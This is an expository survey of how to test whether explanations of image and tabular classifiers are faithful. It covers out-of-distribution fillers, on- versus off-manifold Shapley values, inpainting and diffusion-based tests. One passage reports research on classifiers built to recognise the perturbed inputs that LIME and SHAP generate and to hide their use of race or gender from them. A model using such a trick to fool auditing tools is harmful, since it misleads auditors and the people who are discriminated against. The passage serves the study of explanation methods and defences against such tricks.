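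ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so every position must hold some value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token that also records its position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the tester can leave some out instead of painting over patches. Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a vision transformer roughly the size of ResNet-50. It mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, since ViT-S also had much less bias than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, though dropping them worked better still.

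To see how the bias affects a faithfulness test, Jain and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ViT-S by removing the patches scored highest by four LIME-style explanations: the model's own, one from a copy trained with a different seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, removing patches changed the prediction at roughly the same rate whichever explanation was used. On ViT-S, the prediction changed fastest with the model's own explanation, followed by the copy's, while the ResNet and random explanations had little effect.

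LIME also removes patches to compute its scores, so the bias may have spoiled the ResNet explanations as well as the test. It probably did, because when Jain and colleagues repeated LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top patches agreed across colours barely more than random selections would. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out made the four explanations distinguishable again. This suggests that the unfamiliar black patches were the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the damage was to the explanations and how much to the test.

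Unrealistic inputs can produce confident predictions as well as errors. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a digit classifier that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. To discount such predictions, they propose multiplying the model's probability by a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the altered image resembles the training data. In a deletion test, though, the product would fall both when evidence for the class is removed and when the image becomes unrealistic, so the tester still couldn't separate the two effects.

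### When the true explanation decides what is removed

Removing features can leave an unrealistic input even when the explanation is correct. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested this on graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules by passing lists of numbers, called messages, along the connections between their parts. Many explainers for these networks multiply the messages on each connection by a mask value between 0 and 1. When Luo and colleagues set the masks from known correct explanations, the network's internal representation of the graph still moved clearly away from the original.

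Some movement is to be expected, because masking the rest of the graph really does remove information. The size of the messages is more telling. Let $\eta_e$ be the share of the total squared message size that connection $e$ carries in one layer, and $\rho_e$ its mask value. Luo and colleagues show that masking shrinks the average squared size to at most

$$1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. If the explanation leaves out connections that carry 60% of the total, and the masks set those to zero, at most 40% remains. The rest of the network then receives messages on a scale it did not encounter in training, however good the explanation is.

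For a single layer with unchanged inputs, this follows from arithmetic. Luo and colleagues also derive a shrinkage that accumulates with depth, and their measurements show the gap widening from layer to layer. The measurements are better evidence than the derivation, because masking can also enlarge later messages, for example by removing one of two messages that used to cancel each other.

They also tried replacing messages with random ones of the same length, which greatly reduced the shrinkage for the same explanations. Both versions disrupt the same connections, so the difference comes from how the information is removed, not which information is removed. Their complete explainer, which adds two further components, improved average recall of the correct connections by 8.67% over the best competing explainer across eight benchmarks.

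### Models built to exploit the difference

ResNet-50 finds crosswords in black patches by accident, but a developer could deliberately build a model that treats altered inputs differently from real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a model can hide discrimination. The paper's model used race or gender to decide real cases, but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked like one of the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP generate. Both methods base their explanations mainly on a model's outputs for those variations, so they mostly described the harmless rule.

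The deception worked on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every held-out case in the first two datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. The deception was less complete for SHAP. When the model could not reliably distinguish altered inputs from real ones, both methods correctly identified race as the most important feature. The methods are therefore vulnerable because the model can recognise perturbed inputs. A deletion test using similar inputs could even support the false explanation, because race does not affect the model's outputs for those inputs.

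This proves that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can be unrelated to its behaviour on real ones, but it does not prove that ordinary training separates the two so completely. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the more recent attempts to defend against the attack.

### Extrapolation or interpretation?

Sarpong and Commey draw the strictest conclusion. They write that a model's behaviour on inputs far from the data manifold is "extrapolation, not interpretation", and that its prediction there is undefined in a deeper sense. They recommend keeping perturbations on the manifold, but admit that this requires another model, which also needs checking.

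For support, Sarpong and Commey cite Sara Hooker and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed retraining the model on altered inputs before testing. But Sarpong and Commey describe that work more strongly in one passage than in another. In the weaker version, Hooker's team argued that a drop in output may reflect the shift away from the training data. In the stronger version, the team showed that this shift can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Hase and colleagues credit Hooker's team only with the more modest point that it is hard to tell whether a drop comes from the shift or from the loss of important features. The ResNet-50 experiment by Jain and colleagues is better evidence for the stronger claim, since random explanations did about as well as real ones. Their ViT-S result shows that the claim doesn't hold for every model and every way of removing features.

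A network returns a definite output for any input of the right shape, so calling its output on an unrealistic input "undefined" also goes too far. But the tester has no reason to believe that this output reveals how the network handles realistic inputs. That is a serious problem for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what counted against them. It matters much less to an engineer who wants to know what the network computes, or how it will respond when a camera lens is half covered in mud.

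## When is it right to use inputs that could not occur?

An explanation of a model is a claim about the function the model computes, and that function also covers inputs that could never occur. The direct way to test whether the model uses a particular feature is to change only that feature, even if the resulting input is impossible. Realistic inputs can be worse for this purpose, because when two features always change together in the data, no realistic input can show which of them the model uses.

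### Two thermometers

Suppose a cold store has two thermometers that always agree. A model receives both readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but its output is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second. On a scale where the average reading is 0, both thermometers currently show 1.

If a tester sets only the first reading to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0. Setting only the second to 0 leaves the output at 1. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have never occurred, but testing them shows which reading the model uses.

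Suppose the tester allows only realistic inputs and fills in a missing reading from the other thermometer. Whichever reading is missing, the tester infers from the other that it was 1, so the output stays at 1. Neither feature seems to matter, although the output depends entirely on the temperature. Replacing both readings with the average temperature would lower the output by 1, but the tester still wouldn't know which reading the model uses.

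This matters when a thermometer breaks. If the first thermometer fails and reports 0, the model receives an input that supposedly could not occur, and its output is wrong, whereas a failure of the second doesn't affect the output.

### Shapley values on and off the manifold

Shapley values give the two thermometers some credit even when the replacements are realistic. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Each player receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For a model, the players are the features and the earnings are the output:

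$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group that has already joined, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before feature $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model can't run on half an input, so the tester has to decide what to put in the other slots. There are two standard answers:

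$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big].$$

The off-manifold version keeps the known features and takes the rest from a randomly chosen data point, whether or not the combination could occur. The on-manifold version takes the rest only from data points that match the known features. Many papers call the off-manifold version interventional or marginal and the on-manifold version observational or conditional.

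For the thermometers, the two versions differ in one place:

| Known readings | Off-manifold output | On-manifold output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Off the manifold, the first reading adds 1 whether it joins before or after the second, and the second never adds anything, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. On the manifold, whichever reading joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

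This also happens when the features are correlated but not exact duplicates. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the on-manifold values are $1 - \rho/2$ for the reading the model uses and $\rho/2$ for the other. A correlation of 0.8 therefore gives the unused reading 0.4 of the credit. Extra copies split the credit further. With ten identical thermometers, the only one the model uses would get 0.1.

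### The case for intervention

The theory behind the SHAP software used the on-manifold definition. The software computed off-manifold values as an approximation because they are much easier to estimate, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the theory should have used the off-manifold definition in the first place.

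Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of the world from the number that enters the program. The temperature of the cold store affects both thermometers, but a tester can change the number in the first input slot without changing the second. The numbers in the slots cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Setting one slot by hand gives the tester no information about the others, so the tester should fill those from their ordinary distribution, without adjusting them to match. A feature that the program ignores then always gets a score of zero. They use a duplicate-feature example like the one above to show that on-manifold values can give such a feature a nonzero score.

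They also ran experiments on linear models, with simulated data and measurements from smartphones, and found that off-manifold values were closer than on-manifold values to the correct attribution. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the off-manifold Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far on-manifold values can be from this target, but not that it is the right target.

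### The case for the manifold

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that many different functions agree on all the data. In the cold store, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ give the same output whenever the thermometers agree. The off-manifold Shapley values for these functions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), while the on-manifold values are all (0.5, 0.5). It is reasonable to want the same explanation for models that behave identically on every input they will ever receive.

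The paper's main example concerns sex discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions on over 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

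The zero correctly describes which inputs the new network uses. But it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the network's predictions still favour men, since the predictions had hardly changed. The on-manifold value, however, can't show whether a network uses recorded sex or other features that reveal it. An auditor who suspects a disparity could also compare the predictions for men and women directly, without Shapley values.

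Another objection is that off-manifold values depend on the model's output for nonsensical inputs. Frye and colleagues generated data in which each ordinary point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. The off-manifold explanation should have given those five features the highest scores, but it failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The off-manifold explanation failed because its calculation mixed features from different points, and combining half of a "0" point with half of a "1" point creates a new outlier.

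This is better evidence than the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues, because the correct answer is not simply one side's formula. But that answer still comes from how the data were generated, not from inspecting the detector. A detector could in principle catch every outlier while relying more on some other feature.

The choice between on-manifold and off-manifold inputs also affects how much each removal fraction contributes to the result. A Shapley value averages over every fraction, from one missing feature to all of them. On handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues found that the off-manifold values came mainly from cases where most of the original pixels were still present, because the network could recognize little in heavily mixed images. With on-manifold inputs, far fewer original pixels were enough to affect the network's output.

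The on-manifold approach has a drawback that Frye and colleagues present as a strength. As a model becomes more accurate, its on-manifold values approach a description of how well each feature predicts the label in the data. They demonstrated this on data from a drug use survey, with a model that used a person's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the on-manifold values of the original model. This is useful for studying drug use, but it means that the values for a very accurate model contain almost no information specific to that model.

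Defenders of on-manifold values can best reply to Janzing and colleagues that off-manifold values do not reliably identify what a program uses either. For example, SHAP partly missed the use of race and gender in the deceptive models of Slack and colleagues. But a tester might expose such a model with better comparisons, such as changing only race in a real case. Choosing better realistic inputs cannot solve the thermometer problem, because a model that uses the first thermometer and one that uses the second give the same output on every realistic input.

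### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Off-manifold values are "true to the model", and on-manifold values are "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between on-manifold and off-manifold attributions with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records from 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its off-manifold value was zero. It still received on-manifold credit because it correlates with the inputs, and the other features' shares shrank. An on-manifold attribution can therefore change when the tester adds a column that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues note that this could help detect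 a model that relies indirectly on a protected characteristic, although simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can also do that.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses the example of a bank that rejects loan applicants to argue for being true to the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the off-manifold ranking than the on-manifold one. This result was guaranteed, as their own explanation implies. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear, so a feature's off-manifold value is exactly the drop in log odds from setting it to the average.

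The loan test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the rest stay fixed. In the real world, changing one feature may change another. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt may also improve their credit utilisation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option for such cases, which is to credit a feature with both its direct and indirect effects. This requires knowledge of what causes what, which neither of the other approaches needs.

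To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. On-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes than off-manifold values did. A biologist deciding which genes to study next would want the genes the model skipped to get credit. But off-manifold values did about as well with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes during training. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the on-manifold calculation took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, it may be better to change the model than the explanation method.

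The two kinds of value agree when the features are independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors to remove the conflict. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". It also lists Frye's team on the interventional side, although they defend the opposite position, which suggests that the terminology is confusing.

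### Along the manifold or at right angles to it

In the thermometer example, all the data lie on the line where $x_1 = x_2$. The model's gradient is (1, 0), which splits into a part along the line, (0.5, 0.5), and a part at right angles to it, (0.5, −0.5). The first part equals the on-manifold Shapley values, but only the second part shows which thermometer the model uses.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an attribution lies along the manifold of realistic images. At any image, the directions that lead to other realistic images form the tangent space. The score is the length of the attribution's projection onto this space, divided by the length of the attribution. A score of 1 means the attribution lies entirely along the manifold. A random attribution scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of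 the manifold and $d$ is the number of pixels.

One experiment used a generative model to produce 1,024-pixel digits that vary in only 10 directions, so that the images' manifold was known exactly. Each attribution was scored by the length of its component along the manifold, divided by its total length. Random attributions score about 0.1. The gradient averaged 0.31, the gradient multiplied by the input averaged 0.40, and the gradient of a network trained to resist adversarial changes averaged 0.68. An attribution that scores 0.31 has less than a tenth of its squared length along the manifold.

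Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare attributions. In all 580 comparisons on digits, people judged the part along the manifold to be more visually meaningful than the part at right angles to it. When they compared complete attributions for the same digit, they preferred the one with the higher score 315 times out of 458. In a third task, with small colour photographs, people said in 217 of 253 comparisons that the gradient multiplied by the input highlighted the object better than the gradient alone.

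The study measured what looks meaningful to people and did not test whether the attributions were faithful, so the paper's conclusion that aligned attributions also explain more does not follow from the third result. A faithful map may highlight something other than the object, such as the road beneath a car. In the cold store, a perfectly aligned attribution is (0.5, 0.5), which hides that the model ignores one thermometer.

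*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) recommends perturbing inputs at right angles to the data manifold. In one example, the data lie on a line and the model's decision boundary crosses it. Perturbations at right angles to the line can distinguish this boundary from others that cross at the same point but at a different angle, while perturbations along the line show only where it crosses.

Vu and colleagues also argue that right-angle perturbations distort the overall shape of the data less than perturbations along the manifold do. Suppose two points are 10 units apart and each moves by 1 unit. If they move towards each other along the manifold, the distance between them falls to 8. If they move at right angles to it in opposite directions, the distance rises only to $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}$, or about 10.2. They prove that, for small enough perturbations, any right-angle perturbation of a dataset has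 a counterpart of the same size within the flat space containing the data that distorts the distances at least as much. In simulations on ten datasets, right-angle perturbations also preserved features such as gaps and loops better on average.

These measurements describe the dataset as a whole, so they do not show that an individual altered input is realistic. A right-angle perturbation moves each input directly off the manifold. In the proof, a move into an empty gap between data points also counts as a move along the manifold, provided it stays in the flat space. On-manifold Shapley values would not use such a point.

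A tester who used only right-angle perturbations around one input would miss how the model responds to ordinary variation. In the cold store, they would get the same result for the model $x_1$ as for the model $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, although the second always outputs 0 on real data. EMaP therefore also perturbs a sample of training points from each class.

Vu and colleagues used EMaP to generate the inputs for LIME. On four sets of product reviews, where they knew which words the classifier gave weight to, LIME identified those words more accurately with EMaP than without it. This is evidence of faithfulness, but EMaP also changes how LIME measures the distance between inputs, so the directions may not account for all of the improvement. The perturbations were also tiny, with a noise radius of 0.0001 for images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The results support leaving the manifold by a very small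 distance, but they are weak evidence for making larger changes, such as blacking out a third of a photograph.

### Justifying a comparison by its use

Shanklin and colleagues give a general form to the idea that the right test depends on the purpose. They divide a faithfulness test into three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** the rule for scoring the model's response to each one, such as a drop in the class probability.
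- **Aggregation:** the way the scores combine into one number, such as an average or a correlation.

Eight published tests have been rewritten in this form. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. A tester should be able to justify each part of a test by what the explanation claims, any rules it has to satisfy, and its purpose.

Their case study is the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons in the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official guidance requires the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". That favours off-manifold comparisons, because on-manifold ones could give credit to a factor that the lender's model never used. The procedure makes off-manifold comparisons by mixing the applicant's details with those of an approved profile. It also groups related features, such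 as several measures of credit history, into factors, which should prevent some of the most absurd mixtures.

The choice of approved profile sets the amplitude. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature, but they allow others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the applicant was rejected rather than approved, and is meant to show where the application fell short. One method in the official guidance also uses applicants who only just passed.

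This choice can change the main reason even if the model is linear. Suppose each $1,000 drop in income adds 0.05 to the log odds of default and each missed payment adds 0.8. The applicant earns $30,000 and has missed three payments.

| Approved profile | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold: $40,000, one missed payment | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Very favourable: $90,000, no missed payments | 3.0 | 2.4 |

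Based on the first comparison, the applicant should deal with the missed payments. The second makes income the main reason, mostly because it compares the applicant with someone who earns three times as much.

The removal fraction is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

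Replacing one factor at a time would solve this problem but can miss interactions between factors. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, replacing just one leaves the penalty in place, so the explanation attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a profile near the threshold but does not settle how to treat interactions.

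Amplitude, removal fraction and replacement rule are all part of the comparisons a test makes, so a tester can use the same reasoning to justify a perturbation's magnitude. If the test covers several magnitudes, the tester also needs to justify how the results are combined, because an average can give most of the weight to the largest changes, as infidelity does. The explanation's intended use may also call for an input that has never occurred. An engineer who worries that one of two thermometers will break should change its reading to whatever a broken thermometer reports and leave the other reading alone.

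## Can information be removed while the input stays realistic?

The ideal replacement would remove the evidence in a region without adding new evidence. Picard and colleagues looked for one among the rules commonly used on photographs and found none.

Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on ResNet50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, over 15 attribution methods and 11 replacement rules. The rules included constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the attribution methods changed a great deal from one rule to the next, and was just as unstable on a vision transformer. Another team suggested in 2024 that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would give more stable rankings. When Picard and colleagues tried this with ten rules and twelve attribution methods, the rankings still changed. They suspect that the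 earlier study's rankings looked stable because its rules removed little information.

They then scored each rule on two quantities. The first was how far the model's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) fell as the filler spread across the image. The second was the distance in the network's feature space from the altered image to the nearest training image. Rules that lowered the logits more also pushed the images further from the training data, and no existing rule did well on both. Part of this trade-off may come from the measures, because logits can also fall just because an image is strange. A more basic fault is that, for most of the existing rules, ResNet50 still confidently predicted a class when the image contained nothing but filler.

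### Where the insertion score comes from

Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading because most of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images.

To illustrate why, the table gives invented probabilities of the original class for one image as the share of filler changes. Deletion starts at the left and insertion at the right.

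| Filler | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

The area under each curve is roughly the sum of its row. Images with at least 20% filler account for 78% of the insertion total but only 22% of the deletion total. The probability is high in a deletion test only while the image is nearly intact, but in an insertion test it becomes high as soon as the most important pixels are in place, when most of the image is still filler.

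Picard and colleagues report that 80% of the insertion score accrues on out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score does not. They appear to have chosen 80% as a cut-off. They marked the steps in which each running total reached 80% of its final value, then checked how unusual the images in those steps were. They argue that the rankings stay steady because every insertion test starts from an image far out of distribution, so the attribution that brings the image into distribution in the fewest steps wins, almost regardless of the filler.

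This is a good argument against insertion, but it does not show that deletion avoids the problem. The AOPC measure uses the area over the deletion curve instead of the area under it. In the example, 95% of the area over the curve comes from images with at least 20% filler, although the images and the model's outputs are the same for both measures. The late steps add little to the area under the curve because the probability has already dropped sharply, and it may have dropped because the images were strange.

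### An image that is blank to the model

Grey and black look empty to people, but a network may have learned to treat them as evidence. Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate filler image for each model. They look for an image that produces zero activations in the penultimate layer, so that only the last layer's fixed bias terms determine the class scores:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2.$$

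Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position (its phase). The search changes only the phases $\varphi$ and holds the strengths $r$ at their dataset averages, which keeps the mixture of coarse and fine detail natural. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations. The "blank" images differed greatly across nine models.

This filler gave a better trade-off than the existing rules, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. However, although the activations are zero when the filler covers the whole image, a piece of it pasted into a photograph has edges and neighbours that were not part of the search. Zero activation also doesn't guarantee realism, because the distance to the training data is then the smallest activation length of any training image, which could be large. Picard and colleagues also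 admit that the search may not find the best possible image. A better trade-off is not yet evidence of better rankings, and getting that evidence would require models whose correct attributions are known.

### Filling a hole from its surroundings

A tester can also compute the filler from the pixels around the hole. ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this by noisy interpolation. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) uses a version that sets each missing value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. When some neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together, which produces a smooth patch that blends into the surrounding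 pixels.

Blending also helps because the shape of a removed region can reveal what was in it. Suppose an attribution selects the black sheep exactly, and the tester paints the selection grey. The classifier may still recognise the grey silhouette by its head and four legs. If it does, the perfect attribution does worse in the deletion test than a sloppy one that selected a shapeless blob around the animal. Interpolation softens the outline, and the noise makes the filled area less unnaturally smooth and so harder to spot.

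How much information interpolation removes depends on where the removed pixels are. If an attribution selects the whole sheep, the nearest remaining pixels are grass, so interpolation fills the hole with grass colours. If another selects every second pixel of the sheep, the remaining neighbours are sheep pixels, so interpolation largely restores the animal. A deletion test with this filler is therefore biased toward compact attributions over scattered ones, even when both remove the same fraction of pixels.

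### Painting in a different object

A generative model can fill a hole far more realistically, but Picard and colleagues object to using one. They borrow a well-known example in which a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution highlights the snow. When the tester removes it, the generative model fills the hole with snow again, because the rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene. The prediction stays the same, so the correct attribution fails the test.

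A realistic fill restores whatever the rest of the input implies, so it removes only the information that the surroundings do not already contain. The two thermometers in the cold store had this problem. A better generative model removes even less information, because it can reconstruct more from what remains. In another of Picard's examples, one attribution selects random scattered pixels and another selects a structured region. The generative model reconstructs much the same picture in both cases, so the two attributions get the same deletion score.

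Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, avoid the restoration problem by telling the generative model what to paint. Their test has four steps:

1. Find the classifier's second choice for the image.
2. Remove the highest-scored patches, starting with 10% of the image and going up to 50%.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to fill the gap, using the name of the second-choice class as the prompt.
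4. Count a success only if the classifier now predicts that class.

The last step excludes irrelevant predictions, such as "crossword puzzle", that black patches produce. Cohen and colleagues also weight each success. They compute a new attribution for the second-choice class and check what share of its top pixels either lie in the repainted area or were already among the top pixels for that class in the original image.

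The researchers judged the test by how well it separates real attribution methods from a random choice of pixels. Scores are scaled so that the lowest-scoring method gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and the table shows the gap between the methods' average score and the random choice's score. AlexNet, an older image classifier, only distinguished cats from dogs.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
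|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, inpainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and average colour. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that vision transformers handle missing patches better.

A wide gap shows that the test distinguishes the methods from random choice, but not that it ranks them correctly. The measure ignores the sign of the gap, so a test that ranked random pixels well above the real methods would also score highly. On the convolutional networks, the older rules favoured SmoothGrad, while inpainting favoured GradCAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues think SmoothGrad's scattered maps benefit under the older rules because they create strange inputs. They may be right, but inpainting has the opposite bias, towards compact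 maps. Stable Diffusion struggles to fill isolated pixels, which is why the test uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a compact removed region gives it more room to paint a convincing new object.

The test also measures something different from what deletion measures. If Stable Diffusion paints a cat over part of a dog, the prediction may change because the cat is there, even if the missing part of the dog was unimportant. This is obvious with large gaps, and Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because the inpainting model often just adds another object beyond that. The weighting does not solve the problem, since it relies on the same attribution method the test is meant to evaluate.

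Coverage is also limited, because Cohen and colleagues kept a class only if the classifier recognised at least half of 20 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50. In a user study with 22 people and 656 responses, when inpainting disagreed with the older rules, participants strongly preferred the attributions that inpainting ranked first. Their preference is evidence that these attributions look convincing, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

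### Diffusion with a push away from the class

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents FUD, a method that tries to prevent restoration without adding a rival object. FUD keeps the features an attribution ranks highest, regenerates the others, and records the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. If the attribution is good, confidence should stay high even when few original pixels remain.

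The generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image through many small corrections. FUD starts with the kept pixels in place and random noise everywhere else. Each step then moves the image slightly towards more probable images, and also away from the class $y$ that the classifier originally predicted:

$$x^{t-1} = x^t + c\,\big[\nabla \log P(x^t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x^t)\big] + \sqrt{2c}\,\epsilon.$$

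Here $x^t$ is the image with $t$ steps left, $c$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and points towards realistic images. The second comes from a classifier and points towards images that look more like class $y$. Subtracting it should stop the diffusion model from restoring the missing evidence. After every step, FUD resets the kept pixels to their original values.

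Zhu and colleagues tested how easily a standard detector could distinguish the altered images from real photographs. Each score is the probability that the detector rates an altered image as stranger than a real one, so 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

| Source of the altered images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion with zeros | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Infidelity | 0.78 | 0.82 |
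| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD does best, although ROAD is close behind on ResNet-50 and takes a tiny fraction of the time. FUD takes about four seconds per image with the 100 steps that Zhu and colleagues use.

The choice of test changes which attribution methods look good. A method called ISA had the highest insertion score of the eleven compared, but the second-lowest FUD score. FUD's confidence curves were also smoother. On a scale where 1 means that confidence falls at every step, integrated gradients scored 0.22 under the ordinary tests and 0.69 under FUD on ResNet-50. But this smoothness is only weak evidence in FUD's favor. As the removed region grows, the classifier term can change more pixels and push the confidence lower, so the test itself partly causes the steady decline.

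The close resemblance between FUD's images and the originals is more worrying than reassuring, although Zhu and colleagues also count it in FUD's favour. FUD scores 25.2 on a standard measure of pixel similarity, compared with 18.2 for ROAD and 10.5 for zeros. When it keeps at least half of the pixels, its images are almost indistinguishable from the originals. But an image that restored everything that had been removed would score highest on this measure. If a poor attribution discards something important and the diffusion model restores it, the confidence stays high and the test does not penalise the attribution. The eleven methods did not include a random ordering, which would have shown how often this happens.

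### Does FUD remove evidence or fool the classifier?

To prevent this restoration, the classifier term moves the image in the direction that lowers the probability of the original class fastest. An ordinary adversarial attack moves the image in the same direction, but FUD changes only the removed pixels and also pulls the image towards realistic ones.

A change to an image can lower the probability of a class without removing evidence for it. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum, and one of the removed pixels has a weight of 3 and a value of 0. The pixel contributes nothing to the score, so it holds no evidence to remove. The classifier term still pushes the pixel's value below zero, which lowers the score. The pull towards realistic images limits such changes but may not prevent them, since an adversarial change can be too small to make an image look unnatural.

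One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments adds to the suspicion. They ran 1,000 diffusion steps and switched on the classifier term only for the last 50. At each step they measured how well the classifier's confidence reflected the share of features that FUD had kept. The measure stayed flat until the classifier term came on, then climbed sharply and levelled off within 30 to 40 steps. By that stage, the content of the picture is usually fixed and the diffusion model is adjusting fine detail. Much of FUD's signal therefore seems to come from small adjustments along the classifier's gradient, which is also how an adversarial attack works.

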